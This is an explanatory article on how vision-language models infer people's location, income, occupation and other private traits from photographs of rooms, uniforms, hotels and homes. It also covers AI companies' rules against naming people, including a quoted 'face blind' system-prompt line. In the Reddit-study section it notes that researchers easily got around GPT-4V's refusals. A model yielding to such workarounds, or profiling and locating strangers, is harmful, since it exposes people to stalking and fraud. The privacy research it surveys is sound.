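Researchers could avoid much of this by inventing organisations. For example, they could design a logo for a fictional bakery, print it on bags and photograph them in a staged kitchen. No model can have learned the bakery's name before it is online, so any real business that a model names is a false positive. The researchers could then put up a simple website with the logo and ask the same questions again with search. Correct answers would show that the system had found the bakery, and adding more pictures or reviews in stages would show how much public information it needs.

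## A football logo on a dormitory wall

A photograph of a dormitory room shows a logo on the wall for the Green Bay Packers, an American football team. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023, recognised the logo and answered that the occupant lived in Wisconsin, the team's home state. Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues (2024) published this example in *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models*, an early study of what models can infer about people from the ordinary photographs they post online.

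Recognition is easy here because the Packers' logo, a white G in a green oval, is well known. Linkage is also easy because the team's name includes its only home city. Attribution is much less certain. The logo suggests that someone in the room supports the Packers, but many Packers fans live in other states, and the logo may belong to a roommate.

Tömekçe and colleagues are more cautious than GPT-4V, writing that a Packers fan has a high probability of "living or having lived in Wisconsin". The difference between living there and having lived there matters in a dormitory, because a student who grew up in Wisconsin and moved to Boston may hang up the logo as a reminder of home.

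### The Reddit study

Tömekçe and colleagues collected photographs from Reddit forums on subjects such as interior design, desks, meals and pets. They labelled each picture themselves, using only its contents and unlimited web searches, and recorded an attribute only if they thought they could infer it reliably. They then read the last 100 comments by the person who posted it and dropped any label the comments contradicted. This left 554 labels covering eight attributes.

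The researchers then showed seven models the pictures and asked about one attribute at a time. GPT-4V did best, answering 77.6% of the questions correctly. The best open model, CogAgent-VQA, scored 66.4%.

| Attribute | Labels | GPT-4V correct | What counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 128 | 94.5% | The right one of two options |
| Place of residence | 77 | 87.0% | The right country or better |
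| Place of image | 92 | 79.3% | The right country or better |
| Education | 36 | 77.8% | The right one of six levels |
| Occupation | 31 | 77.4% | The same or a very similar job |
| Age | 82 | 74.4% | A range that mostly overlapped the label |
| Marital status | 26 | 69.2% | Partner or no partner |
| Income | 82 | 46.3% | The right one of five bands |

Some of these results are based on very few labels. GPT-4V was right about marital status in 18 of 26 cases, compared with about 13 expected from coin tosses.

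Only 54 of the 554 labels came from pictures that showed part of a person, such as a hand or a reflection. GPT-4V scored 76.4% on the other 500, so it must have relied mainly on rooms and belongings. Without searching the web, it also got about 80% right on the 133 labels for which the researchers had needed to search. Nearly all of those labels were places. GPT-4V refused many direct questions about the people who had posted the pictures, but Tömekçe and colleagues found its refusals easy to get around.

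The main scores for places are lenient, because an answer counted as correct if it was in the right country, even if the city or state was wrong. When the researchers required the city or state to match wherever the label gave one, GPT-4V's score fell from 87.0% to 58.4% for place of residence and from 79.3% to 34.8% for place of image. Letting the model zoom in on details raised the stricter scores by only 6.5 and 4.3 points.

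Under this rule, "Wisconsin" would have counted as correct in the Packers example even if the student had lived in Ohio, because both states are in the United States. Applying the stricter rule to both kinds of place would lower GPT-4V's overall score from 77.6% to about 66%.

Tömekçe and colleagues were also concerned about how little the model cost to use. Labelling the dataset took them about 40 hours, worth $1,400 at their institution's rate of $35 an hour. GPT-4V processed it in five minutes for $12, which was 480 times faster and about 117 times cheaper. However, the researchers had to work out which attributes each picture revealed, while GPT-4V only had to answer questions they already knew could be answered. Even if the model cost ten times as much on the same task, it would still be far cheaper than a person. People who would never pay an investigator could therefore afford to have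 a model study pictures of thousands of strangers' bedrooms.

### Pictures that reveal nothing

Tömekçe and colleagues kept only attributes that a person could infer and skipped pictures that revealed nothing, so 77.6% is GPT-4V's accuracy on those attributes, not the chance that it would be right about a random photograph. *Who Can See Through You?* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the size of the dataset as about 280 images. With eight attributes each, that makes roughly 2,240 possible labels, of which Tömekçe and colleagues recorded about a quarter. GPT-4V got about 430 labels right, which is 78% of those recorded but only 19% of those possible, although it might have guessed some of the others.

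Because of this selection, the study also couldn't measure how often a model invents an answer when a picture contains no useful evidence. Some of the labels may also be wrong. If a researcher and GPT-4V both guessed from a gaming desk that its owner was a man, and the owner's comments never mentioned gender, the study would have counted the guess as correct even if it was wrong.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Pervasive Blind Spot*, chose their material less selectively. They collected 508 everyday videos that 58 people in China had published online, and compared the models' answers with the facts about those people. They excluded some videos, such as recordings of concerts, but didn't require the rest to reveal anything in particular. The models could answer "unknown". Sixty volunteers each attempted the same task with ten videos.

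Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models had superhuman abilities, because the best model for each attribute was more accurate than the volunteers. But their accuracy figures leave out the "unknown" answers. In one condition, for example, GPT-4o mini named an occupation in only 3.5% of cases, and 76.86% of those answers were right. The last column below gives the share of all cases answered correctly, calculated from the published figures.

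| Who answered | Attribute | Right when answering | "Unknown" | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, sampled frames | Income | 58.1% | 71.0% | 16.8% |
| | Location | 30.6% | 64.7% | 10.8% |
| | Occupation | 68.3% | 56.8% | 29.5% |
| Qwen-VL-Max, full video | Income | 18.4% | 26.2% | 13.5% |
| | Location | 37.3% | 25.7% | 27.7% |
| | Occupation | 35.1% | 24.5% | 26.5% |
| Volunteers | Income | 22.8% | 0.0% | 22.8% |
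| | Location | 31.1% | 32.7% | 20.9% |
| | Occupation | 29.9% | 0.0% | 29.9% |

By this measure, neither model beat the volunteers on income or occupation, and only Qwen beat them on location. But a model that answers "unknown" when it would probably be wrong may be more useful to somebody building profiles than a person who always guesses. Gemini gave an occupation for fewer than half of the videos, but about two-thirds of those answers were correct.

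These models are all from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do better. But no model can infer a person's income from a video that contains no evidence of it.

### How much the logo should count

Tömekçe and colleagues don't report how often a team's logo led GPT-4V to the right state. A rough calculation shows what the answer would depend on. It uses odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

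odds after seeing the logo = odds before × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common the logo is among people who live in Wisconsin than among people who don't:

P(logo | lives in Wisconsin) / P(logo | lives elsewhere).

The figures that follow are illustrative. Suppose the room is in the United States, 1.75% of Americans live in Wisconsin, and people there are 40 times as likely as other Americans to have a Packers logo on the wall. The odds are then

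(0.0175 / 0.9825) × 40 ≈ 0.71,

which corresponds to a probability of 0.71 / 1.71, or about 42%.

Counting people gives the same result. Of 100,000 Americans, 1,750 would live in Wisconsin and 98,250 elsewhere. If 4% of the Wisconsin residents and 0.1% of the others had the logo, that would be 70 people in Wisconsin and about 98 in other states. Although the logo is much rarer outside Wisconsin, most people who have it would live there because the population is so much larger.

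On these figures, the logo would raise the probability of Wisconsin from under 2% to 42%. "Wisconsin" could be the best single guess, but it would still be wrong more often than right. Answering "probably Wisconsin" instead of "Wisconsin" gives the reader some idea of how weak the evidence is.

The result depends heavily on the likelihood ratio, which nobody has measured here. A ratio of 10 would give a probability of 15%, and a ratio of 100 would give 64%. The result depends just as much on what the viewer knew beforehand. If other information had put the chance of Wisconsin at 50%, the same logo with a ratio of 40 would raise it to about 98%.

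### Two cues from one cause

Suppose the room also contains a shopping bag from a regional grocery chain, and that such bags are ten times as common in Wisconsin as elsewhere. If the two cues are independent, the odds rise from 0.71 to about 7.1 and the probability from 42% to 88%. Two cues that are each inconclusive can therefore be fairly strong evidence together.

Independence here has a specific meaning. The bag has to be ten times as common in Wisconsin *among people who already have the logo*:

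P(bag | logo, lives in Wisconsin) / P(bag | logo, lives elsewhere) = 10.

That is often untrue. If the desk held a Packers mug instead of the bag, the mug on its own might also be 40 times as common in Wisconsin, and multiplying both ratios would give a probability of 97%. But a fan in Ohio with the logo on the wall is about as likely to own the mug as a fan in Wisconsin, so the mug adds almost no information once the viewer has seen the logo, and the probability should stay near 42%.

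The bag could have a similar problem, because a student who left Wisconsin for Boston might have brought both it and the logo from home. If many people with the logo in other states used to live in Wisconsin, the bag might be only twice as common among fans in Wisconsin as among fans elsewhere, and the probability would rise to 59% instead of 88%. Both objects would be good evidence that the student once lived in Wisconsin, but weak evidence of where the student lives now.

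When a model lists five clues for one conclusion, they may be much weaker evidence than five independent clues if they all come from the same hobby or childhood.

### What one object tells a model

In *Contextual Inference from Single Objects in Vision-Language Models*, Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2026) measured how well a model can infer a setting from a single object. They used 2,392 examples of objects in eight settings, including kitchens, bedrooms, forests and coasts. They replaced everything except the object with a grey background and asked two open models, LLaVA 1.5 and InternVL3.5, to choose the setting.

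When shown the whole picture, the models were right 96.2% and 97.0% of the time. When shown only the object, LLaVA scored 58.6% and InternVL 53.4%, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. Many of the errors were reasonable, since a model shown only a mirror, for instance, has little basis for choosing between a bathroom and a bedroom. When the researchers accepted any setting in which that type of object had appeared in the dataset, the scores rose to 85.5% and 84.7%.

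Vilas and colleagues also examined which objects were most informative, using two measures. Frequency is P(object | setting), such as the share of kitchens that contain a kettle. Specificity is P(setting | object), such as the share of pictures with a kettle that show a kitchen. In the example above, the Packers logo has a frequency of 4% (the share of Wisconsin rooms that have one) and a specificity of 42% (the share of rooms with the logo that are in Wisconsin).

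Specificity was the best predictor of a correct answer in both models. An increase of one standard deviation in specificity roughly doubled the odds of success, with the object's frequency, size and type held constant. The models evidently do better with objects that point to one setting, as the odds calculation would suggest. That doesn't mean they weigh the evidence correctly, because they had to pick one of eight settings and couldn't express doubt.

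The models could sometimes identify the setting without identifying the object. When LLaVA named an object incorrectly, it still chose the right setting 41.8% of the time, compared with 65.6% when it named the object correctly. InternVL's figures were 31.0% and 60.4%. A model might similarly connect green and gold with Wisconsin even if it couldn't name the team, and a test of logo recognition would miss that association. But this study used ordinary objects and settings, so it offers no direct evidence about brands or people.

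### Ten photographs of one person

People who post one picture of their room often post others. In *The Eye of Sherlock Holmes* (May 2025), Liu, Zhang and colleagues tested how much a model could infer from ten photographs of one person's life. They recruited 251 volunteers from 31 occupations, who supplied 2,510 photographs and the correct answers for 12 attributes, including age, income, health and personality type.

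Their system, HolmesEye, works in five steps:

1. A vision-language model describes each photograph separately.
2. It compares the photographs in groups of three, looking for objects and habits that recur.
3. A language model combines these notes into a first profile and lists what is missing.
4. The vision-language model looks at all the photographs again to answer questions about the gaps.
5. The language model decides on the final profile.

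HolmesEye scored 90.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The same model scored 79.7% when it received all the photographs and a single set of instructions. Fifty people with higher education, who could use search engines, scored 75.5% on a sample of the profiles. They took eleven and a half minutes per profile, while HolmesEye took about three and a half.

Comparing photographs seems to have helped. Without the second step, the average fell to 84.9%, and the score for occupation fell from 94.3% to 79.6%. For example, one picture of a hospital corridor could come from a visit, but several pictures of the same corridor suggest a job.

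However, Liu and colleagues gave partial credit for near misses on attributes such as income, so 90.5% is not the share of attributes that the system got exactly right. For region, occupation, age and personality type, Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged how close each answer was, including its own answers in the best-performing version. The volunteers had also chosen photographs that subtly reflected their attributes, and some had replaced their own with similar public images. The score is therefore weak evidence of how well the system would do with ten random pictures from somebody's phone.

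The researchers also varied the number of photographs. With one set of instructions, Claude's score rose from 62.2% with five photographs to 79.7% with ten, but only to 80.1% with eleven. Other models levelled off in the same way. Later photographs may mostly repeat earlier cues, like the mug beside the logo, or the models may have had trouble keeping track of so many pictures. Liu and colleagues found that groups of three worked better than groups of five or seven, which supports the second explanation without ruling out the first.

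HolmesEye also started with photographs already known to belong to one person. Someone working from anonymous accounts would first have to establish that the photographs came from the same person. *MultiPriv* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of linking in more than 50 models, using records of 40 invented people. But names, faces and other explicit identifiers connected the records, so the results don't show whether a model could match two accounts from the same logo and lamp appearing in both.

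### Rating the risk of combined cues

Cues can also combine to single out one person. Millions of people share a gender and thousands share a postcode, but Tsaprazlis, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Privacy*, cite an estimate that postcode, date of birth and gender together uniquely identify 87% of the US population. They argue that a photograph's risk likewise depends on how its details combine, and sort those details into four levels:

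| Level | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identifies someone by itself | Recognisable face, passport number |
| 2 | Refers to a person or reveals something sensitive | Full name, medical condition |
| 3 | Helps identify or profile someone when combined with other details | Age, occupation, clues to location |
| 4 | Usually harmless | Belongings, home interiors |

The Packers logo would probably be at level 3, as a clue to location, and the furniture at level 4.

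To score a picture, they count the attributes at each level, *c₁* to *c₄*, and calculate

330*c₁* + 30*c₂* + 5*c₃* + *c₄*.

They then rescale the result to a range set by the level of the picture's most serious attribute. The range is 0.292 to 0.514 for level 3 and 0.514 to 0.711 for level 2.

The weights ensure that one attribute at a higher level outweighs any combination from lower levels, which conflicts with the framework's main idea. Postcode, date of birth and gender are all at level 3, so a picture that reveals only those three details gets a score below 0.514. A picture that reveals only a full name gets at least 0.514, even if thousands of people share that name. Harmless details raise the score as they accumulate, but never as much as the 87% estimate suggests they should.

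Tsaprazlis and colleagues asked eight models to rate 6,736 images, labelled for 22 attributes, for severity on a scale from 0 to 1. Without guidance, Gemini 3 Flash placed 40.3% of the images at the right one of four severity levels, and its ratings were 0.166 too low on average. When the instructions described the levels, it placed 70.3% correctly and the average bias in its ratings fell almost to zero. GPT-5.2 improved from 31.6% to 63.2%. Gemini had an advantage because the researchers had used it and GPT-5.1 to label the attributes.

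The models were worst at rating pictures whose risk came from a combination of cues, and tended to rate these pictures as nearly safe. An app that used such a model to warn people before they posted a photograph might flag a visible passport but miss a room with a team logo, a grocery bag and a view of the street. The study measured only how closely the ratings matched the formula, and did not test whether anyone could identify the people in the pictures.

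### Income, health and religion

Income is the sensitive attribute with the most evidence, and the results vary enormously:

| Study | Material | Scoring | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tömekçe and colleagues | One photograph, if a person could infer income from it | Five bands | 46.3% (GPT-4V) |
| Zhang and colleagues | One everyday video | Six bands, "unknown" answers left out | 18.4% (Qwen-VL-Max) |
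| Liu and colleagues | Ten photographs chosen by the person | Partial credit for near misses | 93.6% (HolmesEye with Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |

The differences probably come more from the choice of material and the scoring than from the models. Random guessing among six bands would score about 17%, so Qwen-VL-Max did barely better than chance. Liu and colleagues also found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o too often placed people in higher social and economic groups.

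Zhang and colleagues tested which objects affected the answers by hiding one type at a time. Hiding televisions lowered accuracy on income by 4.97 percentage points, so televisions provided some evidence. Hiding mobile phones raised accuracy on location by 8.59 points, even though the model's output had listed phones as an important clue, with an average contribution of 92.9%. As with the written reasoning in the BMW test, GPT-4V's mention of the Packers logo therefore doesn't prove that the logo affected its answer.

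These were types of object, not brands. A model might infer more from an expensive make of television than from the presence of one, but this experiment doesn't measure that.

There is less evidence on health. Tömekçe and colleagues deliberately left out sensitive attributes such as mental health. HolmesEye scored 87.8% on health status, but it used everything in the ten photographs, so the figure doesn't show what it could have inferred from products alone. Fan and colleagues wrote questions about private attributes for 522 photographs and found that three older models answered between 77% and 94% of them, counting wrong answers as well as right ones.

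Medicine differs from the football logo because a box of insulin on a kitchen counter is very strong evidence that someone has diabetes, but in a household of four it doesn't show who, even with a caption such as "my kitchen". Models may also fail to treat such a picture as sensitive. When Tsaprazlis and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash ignore the faces in some of their images, it often rated medical scenes as almost harmless because nothing else identified the patient.

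No published study appears to measure how accurately models infer religion from products. The odds calculation suggests they could often be wrong even when the product is a good clue. In an invented town of 1,000 households, 50 are Muslim. A packet of halal chicken is visible in kitchen photographs from 30 of those 50 households, and from 57 of the other 950 because a local supermarket stocks it. The packet is ten times as common in the Muslim households, but a model that labelled every household with the packet as Muslim would be wrong about 57 of the 87.

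## Schools, homes and hotels identified from details in photographs

Linking an organisation to one particular place often depends on details that don't show a name, such as a school tie, a bedspread or a washing machine. Human trafficking investigators have worked on this problem for years, because photographs of victims often show hotel rooms or school uniforms. Most of their systems compare a photograph with a reference collection, but a vision-language model can try to identify the place without one.

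### A school from its uniform

When police find a picture of a trafficked child in uniform, they note the colour and texture of each garment and look for schools that match. They also use any information about where the picture came from, because many schools dress alike. Mukherjee, Sederholm and colleagues (2021), in *A machine learning pipeline for aiding school identification from child trafficking images*, set out to speed up this work. Their team, from Microsoft and the non-profit Global Emancipation Network, built a prototype with two steps:

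1. A classifier decides whether the child is wearing a school uniform.
2. A second model picks a colour for each of six garments (shirt, trousers, coat, jumper, dress and tie), or marks the garment as absent.

The researchers left the third step, searching for schools with those colours, for future work. The prototype therefore describes a uniform without naming a school, and the researchers do not report how often it would lead police to the right school.

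The classifier classified 96% of the test pictures correctly. It did about as well on a school the researchers had left out of its training, so it hadn't just memorised particular uniforms. But all the uniform pictures came from ten UK schools, while the pictures of casual clothes came from volunteers' friends and families. The classifier may have partly learned to tell school photographs from family snapshots, and testing it on a left-out school wouldn't reveal that.

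For the second step, the researchers used about 4,000 pictures from the websites of 80 UK schools. The model did better than random guessing on every garment, but it sorts colours into only six groups, which combine red with brown, blue with purple, and black with grey, so it can't distinguish a navy jumper from a purple one. It also ignores stripes and crests.

If 15% of the 2,000 schools in a hypothetical region have a uniform of white shirt, grey trousers and blue jumper, recognising those colours perfectly would still leave 300 possible schools. A striped tie used by one in 30 of those schools would cut the list to ten, and a legible crest might identify the school. A current vision-language model could describe the tie and crest and search school websites for them, but if neither was visible, it could not narrow the list below 300 from the uniform.

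### A hotel from its furniture

*Hotels-50K* (Stylianou, Xuan and colleagues, 2019) measured both recognition, which here means naming a hotel chain from a picture of a bedroom, and linkage, which means finding the branch. The researchers collected over a million pictures of 50,000 hotels from travel websites and from TraffickCam, an app that lets travellers contribute photographs of their rooms. Their system uses a form of reference matching, ranking the stored pictures by similarity to a new photograph.

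The most similar picture came from the right chain 42.5% of the time, but from the right hotel only 8.1% of the time. Police usually mask the victim before searching, so the researchers also covered parts of the test photographs with silhouettes of people:

| Test photographs | Right hotel first | In the first 10 pictures | In the first 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing covered | 8.1% | 17.6% | 34.8% |
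| Largest silhouettes | 4.2% | 10.5% | 24.0% |

Hotel chains buy the same headboards and carpets for many branches. Kamath, Rolwes and colleagues (2021) point out in *The 2021 Hotel-ID to Combat Human Trafficking Competition Dataset* that two rooms in one hotel may have little in common while rooms in different branches look alike. A search that puts the right hotel among the first 100 pictures a third of the time is still useful to an investigator, who can check all 100.

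A single unusual object can be more informative than the whole room. *Design and Evaluation of Camera-Centric Mobile Crowdsourcing Applications* (Stylianou, Brachman and colleagues, 2024) describes an investigator who notices a distinctive lamp and wants to find every room with a similar one. *Plug to Place* (Aftab, Adams and Scanlon, 2025) cites a system that used separate models for different types of object and identified the right hotel almost 80% of the time, compared with 60% for a method that used the full image. That system chose among 3,110 hotels, so its score isn't comparable with the 8.1% above.

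These systems depend on having the hotel in their collection. *Revisiting Hotels-50K and Hotel-ID* (2022) notes that the original tests used only branches that were also in the training data, and adds harder tests with branches and chains missing from that data.

### What a plug socket can rule out

Aftab and colleagues looked for a cue that works without a picture of the hotel. Countries standardise their electrical sockets, so their system finds a socket in the room, assigns it to one of 12 types and lists the countries that use that type.

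The detector missed about a fifth of the sockets in testing. The second stage identified the socket type correctly 91.2% of the time. Aftab and colleagues report 96% accuracy on countries for the final step, but only for results where the system's confidence was above 90%.

Even a correctly identified socket may match several countries. Britain, Ireland and Malaysia, for example, all use the same three-pin type. Sockets are therefore most useful for shortening a list of possible locations based on other details. If a bedspread matches 40 branches of a hotel chain across Europe, a British socket would eliminate most of them.

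### Raven and the washing machine

Photographs of home interiors are harder to collect than those of hotels, but owners publish many of them when renting or selling. TechSpot's *Police are using AI to locate homes from a single interior photo* (2026) summarises an October 2026 report by 404 Media that the Los Angeles Police Department and the Miami-Dade Sheriff's Office were using a tool called Raven to locate homes from interior photographs. Raven's maker, Graylark Technologies, previously called the tool GeoSpy and designed it to recognise outdoor features such as architecture and soil.

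Graylark's chief executive, Daniel Heinen, demonstrated a regional search with a photograph of a washing machine and dryer. 404 Media confirmed that the text in the results came from listings on the rental sites Airbnb and Vrbo. Another demonstration suggested that Raven also used pictures from the property site Zillow. Airbnb said it was reviewing the case, and Zillow said its terms forbid scraping.

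Raven picks out distinctive details in a picture and searches for them in other photographs of the same property, so it can match a guest's snapshot with a different picture in the owner's advertisement. Graylark may use a vision-language model to find or describe those details, but the address comes from a stored listing. Raven is therefore an image-matching system in practice, which is why it works only for certain properties.

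404 Media's check is good evidence of where some of the results come from, but it doesn't show how often the results are right. TechSpot reports no accuracy figure from Graylark, the police or independent testers, and no case in which Raven led police to the right home. Heinen claims only that a match can give investigators "a location lead they can verify and pursue".

Verification matters because common appliances and fitted kitchens appear in many homes. If a system compares a photograph with *N* other homes and wrongly accepts each with probability *q*, the expected number of false matches is

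*N* × *q*.

A hypothetical search of one million homes with a false-match rate of one in 100,000 would return ten wrong homes on average. If the right home also matched, it would be one of about eleven results. Restricting the search to a region with 20,000 homes would reduce the expected number of false matches to 0.2. But if the right home isn't among the homes searched, every match is wrong, however small the region.

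### Travel photographs and the right city

McAfee, which sells protection against scams, ran a much larger test on travel photographs, reported in *AI Can Find Your Location 91% of the Time* (2026). Google's Gemma 3 27B gave the right city and country for 87% of 21,236 pictures, and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL 30B did so for 91%. Under this scoring, "Paris, France" would be a correct answer for a photograph of any hotel room in Paris.

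The company's technology chief, Steve Grobman, described the result more loosely in ABC7 Chicago's *AI scammers may use vacation photos to expose travelers' locations, experts warn* (2026). He said 91% of the images contained "some clue" to the location, which could mean anything from a country to a street.

The figures also don't measure consumer chatbots, because McAfee ran both models on its own computers. Its employees separately tried ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot on personal photographs. McAfee says accuracy was somewhat lower but gives no numbers. In one example, Claude correctly placed a close-up of tulips at Keukenhof, a Dutch garden. So many tourists photograph tulips there that Keukenhof could be a good guess even if nothing in the picture distinguished it from other gardens.

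The choice of photographs probably explains much of the high score. McAfee used public image collections and found that landmarks and popular destinations were easiest to identify, while accuracy was lower for hotel rooms, rural roads and generic beaches.

*Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025), a broader study, had very different results. It tested 25 models on four sets of photographs. The best, OpenAI's o3, named the right city 41.3% of the time on average. Gemma 3 27B, which scored 87% in McAfee's test, scored only 2.3%. That seems too low to reflect its ability, and there may have been a problem with the prompts or with the processing of the answers. Grainge and colleagues say the Gemma models consistently failed to give direct predictions, and their table has identical scores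 for the 12B and 27B versions in every column.

They also found that GPT-4.1 came within a kilometre of the right place for 61% of pictures that resembled social media posts. About 85% of the pictures in that collection contain text, so a model could often read a shop sign or menu. The collection has 1,000 pictures, but every model's score is a whole percentage, which suggests that the researchers used only 100 of them. In that case, the margin of error would be about ten points either way. GPT-4.1 came within 100 kilometres for only 11.6% of street views from around the world.

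### Photographs taken at home

*Doxing via the Lens* (Luo, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tests how well a model can find somebody's house, which neither of the previous tests shows. Its dataset, DoxBench, contains 500 new photographs from six areas of California, including selfies and pictures of private homes and of reflections in cars and windows. The researchers composed some scenes to show house numbers, licence plates and other identifying features.

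An answer counted as precise if it was within 1,850 feet (564 metres) of the right place, the distance used in California's privacy law. The table compares this standard with the ones used in the other tests.

| Test | Photographs | Correct if | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAfee | Travel pictures | City and country are right | 91% (Qwen3-VL 30B) |
| Grainge and colleagues | Similar to social media posts | Within 1 km | 61% (GPT-4.1) |
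| Luo and colleagues | New pictures from California | Within 564 m | 19.7% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

The models in DoxBench had one guess. With three guesses, GPT-5 did best, at 22.0%. The 268 people tested, who had little experience of locating photographs, scored 6.0%. On average, models were about 11 percentage points less accurate on private homes than on portraits in public places.

In a suburb, a guess within 564 metres can still leave hundreds of possible homes, because a circle with that radius covers almost exactly one square kilometre. GPT-5's median error was 4.35 kilometres with one guess, and Luo and colleagues removed outliers before calculating it. Each model's median also covers only the photographs for which it gave a usable address. GPT-4o had the lowest median error, 0.40 kilometres, but gave an address for only 13% of the photographs. It scored 6.0% within 564 metres, the same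 as the human volunteers.

Web search and image tools may close some of the gap. On 50 extra pictures from Google Street View, o3 was precise for 17 (34%) with tools and eight (16%) without. The newest of these models is from 2025, so current models with search would probably do better.

### From street signs to rubbish bins

Luo and colleagues also studied the clues behind 596 answers in which o3, GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right metropolitan area. They used a model to sort the clues into 102 categories. Architecture, regional styles, vegetation and lighting were among the most common. So were street signs, other official signs, licence plates and rubbish collection, which presumably includes the design of bins. When o3 had access to tools, it most often cited street layout and front gardens.

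The list comes from the models' written reasoning, so hiding a clue is a better test of whether it mattered. o3 identified a church in Suzhou, China, from one photograph. When the researchers covered the church's steel cross, o3 could still name Suzhou from the water and skyline, but it could no longer identify the church.

In other pictures, covering one clue made little difference because the remaining clues were enough. Luo and colleagues describe individual examples and don't say how often each outcome occurred. A larger test could cover the shop signs in every picture and measure how far accuracy fell, which would show how much a model's apparent ability to recognise places depends on reading signs.

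### Recognising the photographer

A model can also get a location right without recognising the place. *Where or Who?* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that test photographs often come from people whose other pictures are in the training data or reference collection. If someone has uploaded fifty pictures of Lisbon taken with the same camera, a matching system can use them as a shortcut to locate the fifty-first. In four of the five benchmarks the researchers checked, between 56% and 98% of test images were taken by someone with other pictures in the reference data.

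To measure the effect, the researchers removed those photographers' pictures from the reference data and, as a control, separately removed the same number of pictures at random. They tested GeoRanker, a specialised system that searches a collection of stored images, on one set of Flickr photographs. It located 25.1% of them to within a kilometre in the control but only 12.1% without the photographers' pictures, so about half of its success had depended on those pictures.

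The general vision-language models still scored 24.3% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) and 17.2% (GPT-6.1 Sol), and rose to first and second place. The benchmarks had exaggerated what the specialised systems could do, so Jiang and colleagues conclude that the usual rankings understate the privacy risk from general models compared with specialised ones.

The experiment can't rule out that Google or OpenAI trained their vision-language models on public Flickr pictures by the same photographers. The models' scores stayed the same because the researchers changed nothing that these models use. McAfee used public image collections, so the same doubt applies to its 91%.

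DoxBench uses new photographs, which avoids much of this problem, at least for models that predate its release. GIJN, a network for investigative journalists, describes a similar precaution by the research group Bellingcat, which tested 24 models on its own holiday photographs. Bellingcat dropped five of the original 25 photographs because it had already published them. Google's AI Mode did best, but 20 photographs are too few to rank the models reliably. McAfee also has 102 pictures that its volunteers had never posted, and publishing the models' scores on those would be a useful check.

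### Investigators, scammers and stalkers

The danger of a given level of accuracy depends on what someone wants to do with the answer. A scammer may need only the country, and a wrong guess wastes only one message. Grobman told ABC7 Chicago that a criminal could pose as an official and threaten a traveller over an unpaid exit tax. McAfee's city-level test is relevant to that kind of fraud, though it provides almost no evidence about whether a model can find a home.

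Narrowing a city to a neighbourhood could be enough to put someone in danger, because a stalker can then search for the address in person or on Street View. Stalkers were locating people from photographs before vision-language models existed. Luo and colleagues based their reflection tests on a 2019 case in which a stalker worked out a Japanese singer's address from reflections in her eyes in a photograph. The models lower the skill required. When GeoSpy was still open to the public, some people on the company's Discord server asked for help with stalking women.

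Graylark responded by restricting the tool to businesses and governments. This keeps out casual users, but TechSpot also reports accusations that dozens of police officers used licence-plate readers to stalk women. Mukherjee and colleagues planned to require legally binding limits on how police could use their uniform system. A general chatbot has no such agreement with its users, and often can't tell a worried parent from a stalker. *Do Vision-Language Models Respect Contextual Integrity in Location Disclosure?* (Yang, 2026) tested whether 14 models adjust how precisely they give a location to suit the situation in the picture. The models often revealed too much in sensitive situations.

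Matching details in photographs can help investigators greatly, because a uniform or a bedspread may be the only evidence of where a child is, and even a list of 100 possible hotels narrows the search. But treating the first result as an answer is dangerous, because police could arrive at the home of someone who merely owns the same washing machine. They need evidence independent of the match, such as a booking record or a distinctive mark on the wall.

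Heinen promotes Raven for trafficking cases in short-term rentals, where dozens of guests may use the same bedroom in a year. Even with the right address, police would still need the date and the guest's name.

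## AI companies' rules on naming people in pictures

Anyone can show a photograph to a general chatbot, so what the chatbot reveals depends largely on what its developer has trained or instructed it to refuse. Most published rules are about naming the people in a picture, so they leave out much of what someone can learn from a lanyard or a school uniform.

### OpenAI's rules for GPT-4V

OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), a safety report on the model that later identified the Packers logo, lists three kinds of request about people that the company trained it to refuse:

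- Identity, such as who somebody is or whether two pictures show the same person.
- Sensitive traits, such as age or race.
- Ungrounded inferences, meaning conclusions that nothing in the picture or the question supports.

In tests with pictures of celebrities, politicians and OpenAI's own employees, GPT-4V refused to identify people more than 98% of the time. It also refused every request for an ungrounded inference, meaning a conclusion that the picture or text didn't support. But OpenAI had designed these refusals for pictures that contain people, which may be why the model could still infer occupations from pictures of rooms and belongings in the Reddit study.

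The word "ungrounded" is also open to interpretation. One of OpenAI's examples is the question "what job does she have?", which can't be answered from an ordinary portrait. But if the woman is wearing a paramedic's uniform, the picture contains evidence of her job, so the rule arguably doesn't apply.

OpenAI relied partly on GPT-4V's limits to protect people's locations. It wrote that the model's guesses generally went no deeper than the city, which made it less likely that the model alone could find someone's precise location. But by 2025, in the test by Grainge and colleagues, GPT-4.1 placed most pictures resembling social media posts to within a kilometre.

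OpenAI left open whether models should name public figures such as Alan Turing. Although GPT-4V refused requests to name people, an OpenAI researcher said the technology could identify those well known enough to have a Wikipedia page, according to Biometric Update's *ChatGPT facial recognition potential makes OpenAI nervous*. The company was holding the feature back partly because some places require consent to use biometric data.

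### From faces to names at Anthropic

A system prompt is a set of instructions a company gives a model at the start of each conversation. The 2024 versions in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Sonnet 3.5* (2024) include the line "Claude always responds as if it is completely face blind." If a picture contained a face, Claude was not supposed to name anyone in it or hint that it recognised them. It could ask the user who the person was and then discuss that person, without confirming that the picture showed them.

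Claude was to "respond normally" if the picture contained no face, so the rule would not have covered the kitchen photograph with the lanyard. For pictures with faces, the instruction was unclear about name tags. Claude was not to name anyone, but it was also to describe the picture as someone unable to recognise people would, and such a person can still read a name tag.

Willison (2024) pointed out in *Anthropic Release Notes* that Anthropic used these prompts only in its own consumer products. Developers who built their own apps on Claude got the model without the instruction.

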